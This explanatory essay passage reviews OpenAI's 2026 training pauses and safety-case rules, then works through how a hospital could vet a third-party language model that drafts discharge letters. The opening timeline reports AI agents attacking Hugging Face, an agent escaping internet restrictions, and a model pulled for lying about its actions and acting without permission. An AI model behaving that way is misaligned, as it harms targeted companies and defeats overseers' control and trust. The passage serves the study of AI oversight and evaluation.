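- In July, OpenAI described failures that its tests had missed, which staff saw while using a model built for long tasks. It paused access and built new tests before restoring some of it (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)).
- Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
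- In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives the attack as one reason. The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities.
- In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

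It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was dishonest about what it had done and acted without permission more often than its predecessor.

Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives more detail on the guidelines. Someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

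These rules address two weaknesses in DeepMind's case by requiring a critic and a plan for when the argument fails. They also partly answer the complaint that developers leave safety until release. Feakins and colleagues, though, warn against separate safety cases for each stage, because problems can pass from one stage to the next. But the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever a run stops. Auditors are supposed to have enough access to check the case, and their reports would be better evidence than the guidelines.

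By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts the proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out fully would be a very large improvement.

### A hospital that cannot see inside the model

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts discharge letters from patients' records. The software's supplier uses a language model that comes from another company and runs on that company's computers. The hospital cannot inspect the model's training data or inner workings, and usually the supplier cannot either. The hospital may not know what instructions the supplier gives the model with each record.

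The developer's safety documents mostly concern other dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks as defined by a California law and the EU AI Act. It may reassure a government worried about cyberattacks, but it does not provide evidence that a letter lists the right drugs.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could describe the general ways in which their models go wrong, and product makers could then work out what each would mean in their own setting. One known weakness is poor performance on material unlike the training data, which in this hospital might include scanned handwritten charts from one ward. They acknowledge that the idea is speculative, but the hospital can already consider what would happen if a letter left out a drug, added one or gave the wrong dose.

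The supplier may offer a second AI that checks each letter. Suppose the first leaves out a stopped drug in 1 letter in 200, and the checker misses 1 in 10 such omissions. If their errors are independent, the error gets through in 1 letter in 2,000. But if both use the same underlying model, the checker may overlook the same things. If it then misses 6 in 10, the error gets through in about 1 letter in 330. The hospital should therefore ask which model the checker uses, and test the two together.

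An update can change the letters even if the product looks the same. A newer model is not necessarily safer, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed, and an unchanged error rate can hide new errors. Suppose the old and new versions each write the same 1,000 letters and get 12 wrong, but only 4 letters are wrong in both. The new version then gets 8 letters wrong that the old one got right. Staff may have learned to double-check letters for patients who take many drugs, while the new errors may be in letters for patients who changed wards.

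If the software counts as a medical device, a change control plan may cover some of these updates. Otherwise the hospital has to rely on its contract, which could require notice of every model change, a period when both versions are available, and a record of which version wrote each letter.

The hospital can gather its own evidence because it has things DeepMind's safety case lacked, including a definite use, known staff and harms it can name. Pharmacists could agree on the correct drug list for each of 1,000 past patients, and the hospital could test every new version on those records before staff use it. It should not share the correct lists with the supplier, which might tune the product to them. Rerunning some of the cases every week could also reveal an unannounced update, once the hospital knows how much the letters vary when nothing has changed.

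Past records will not show how staff respond to the drafts, so the hospital also needs to check signed letters. If 1.2 per cent of letters had a wrong drug list before an update and 2.4 per cent do afterwards, a sample of 200 would contain about 2 bad letters before and 5 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 and 24, which is much clearer evidence of a change. At three minutes a letter, checking 1,000 letters takes 50 hours after each update, so a hospital whose supplier updates the model every month may have to skip some versions.

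The hospital cannot skip new versions forever, because developers retire old models. If the developer retires the old version before the hospital has finished testing the new one, doctors will have to write the letters themselves, and the hospital must make sure they still have the time and practice to do it.
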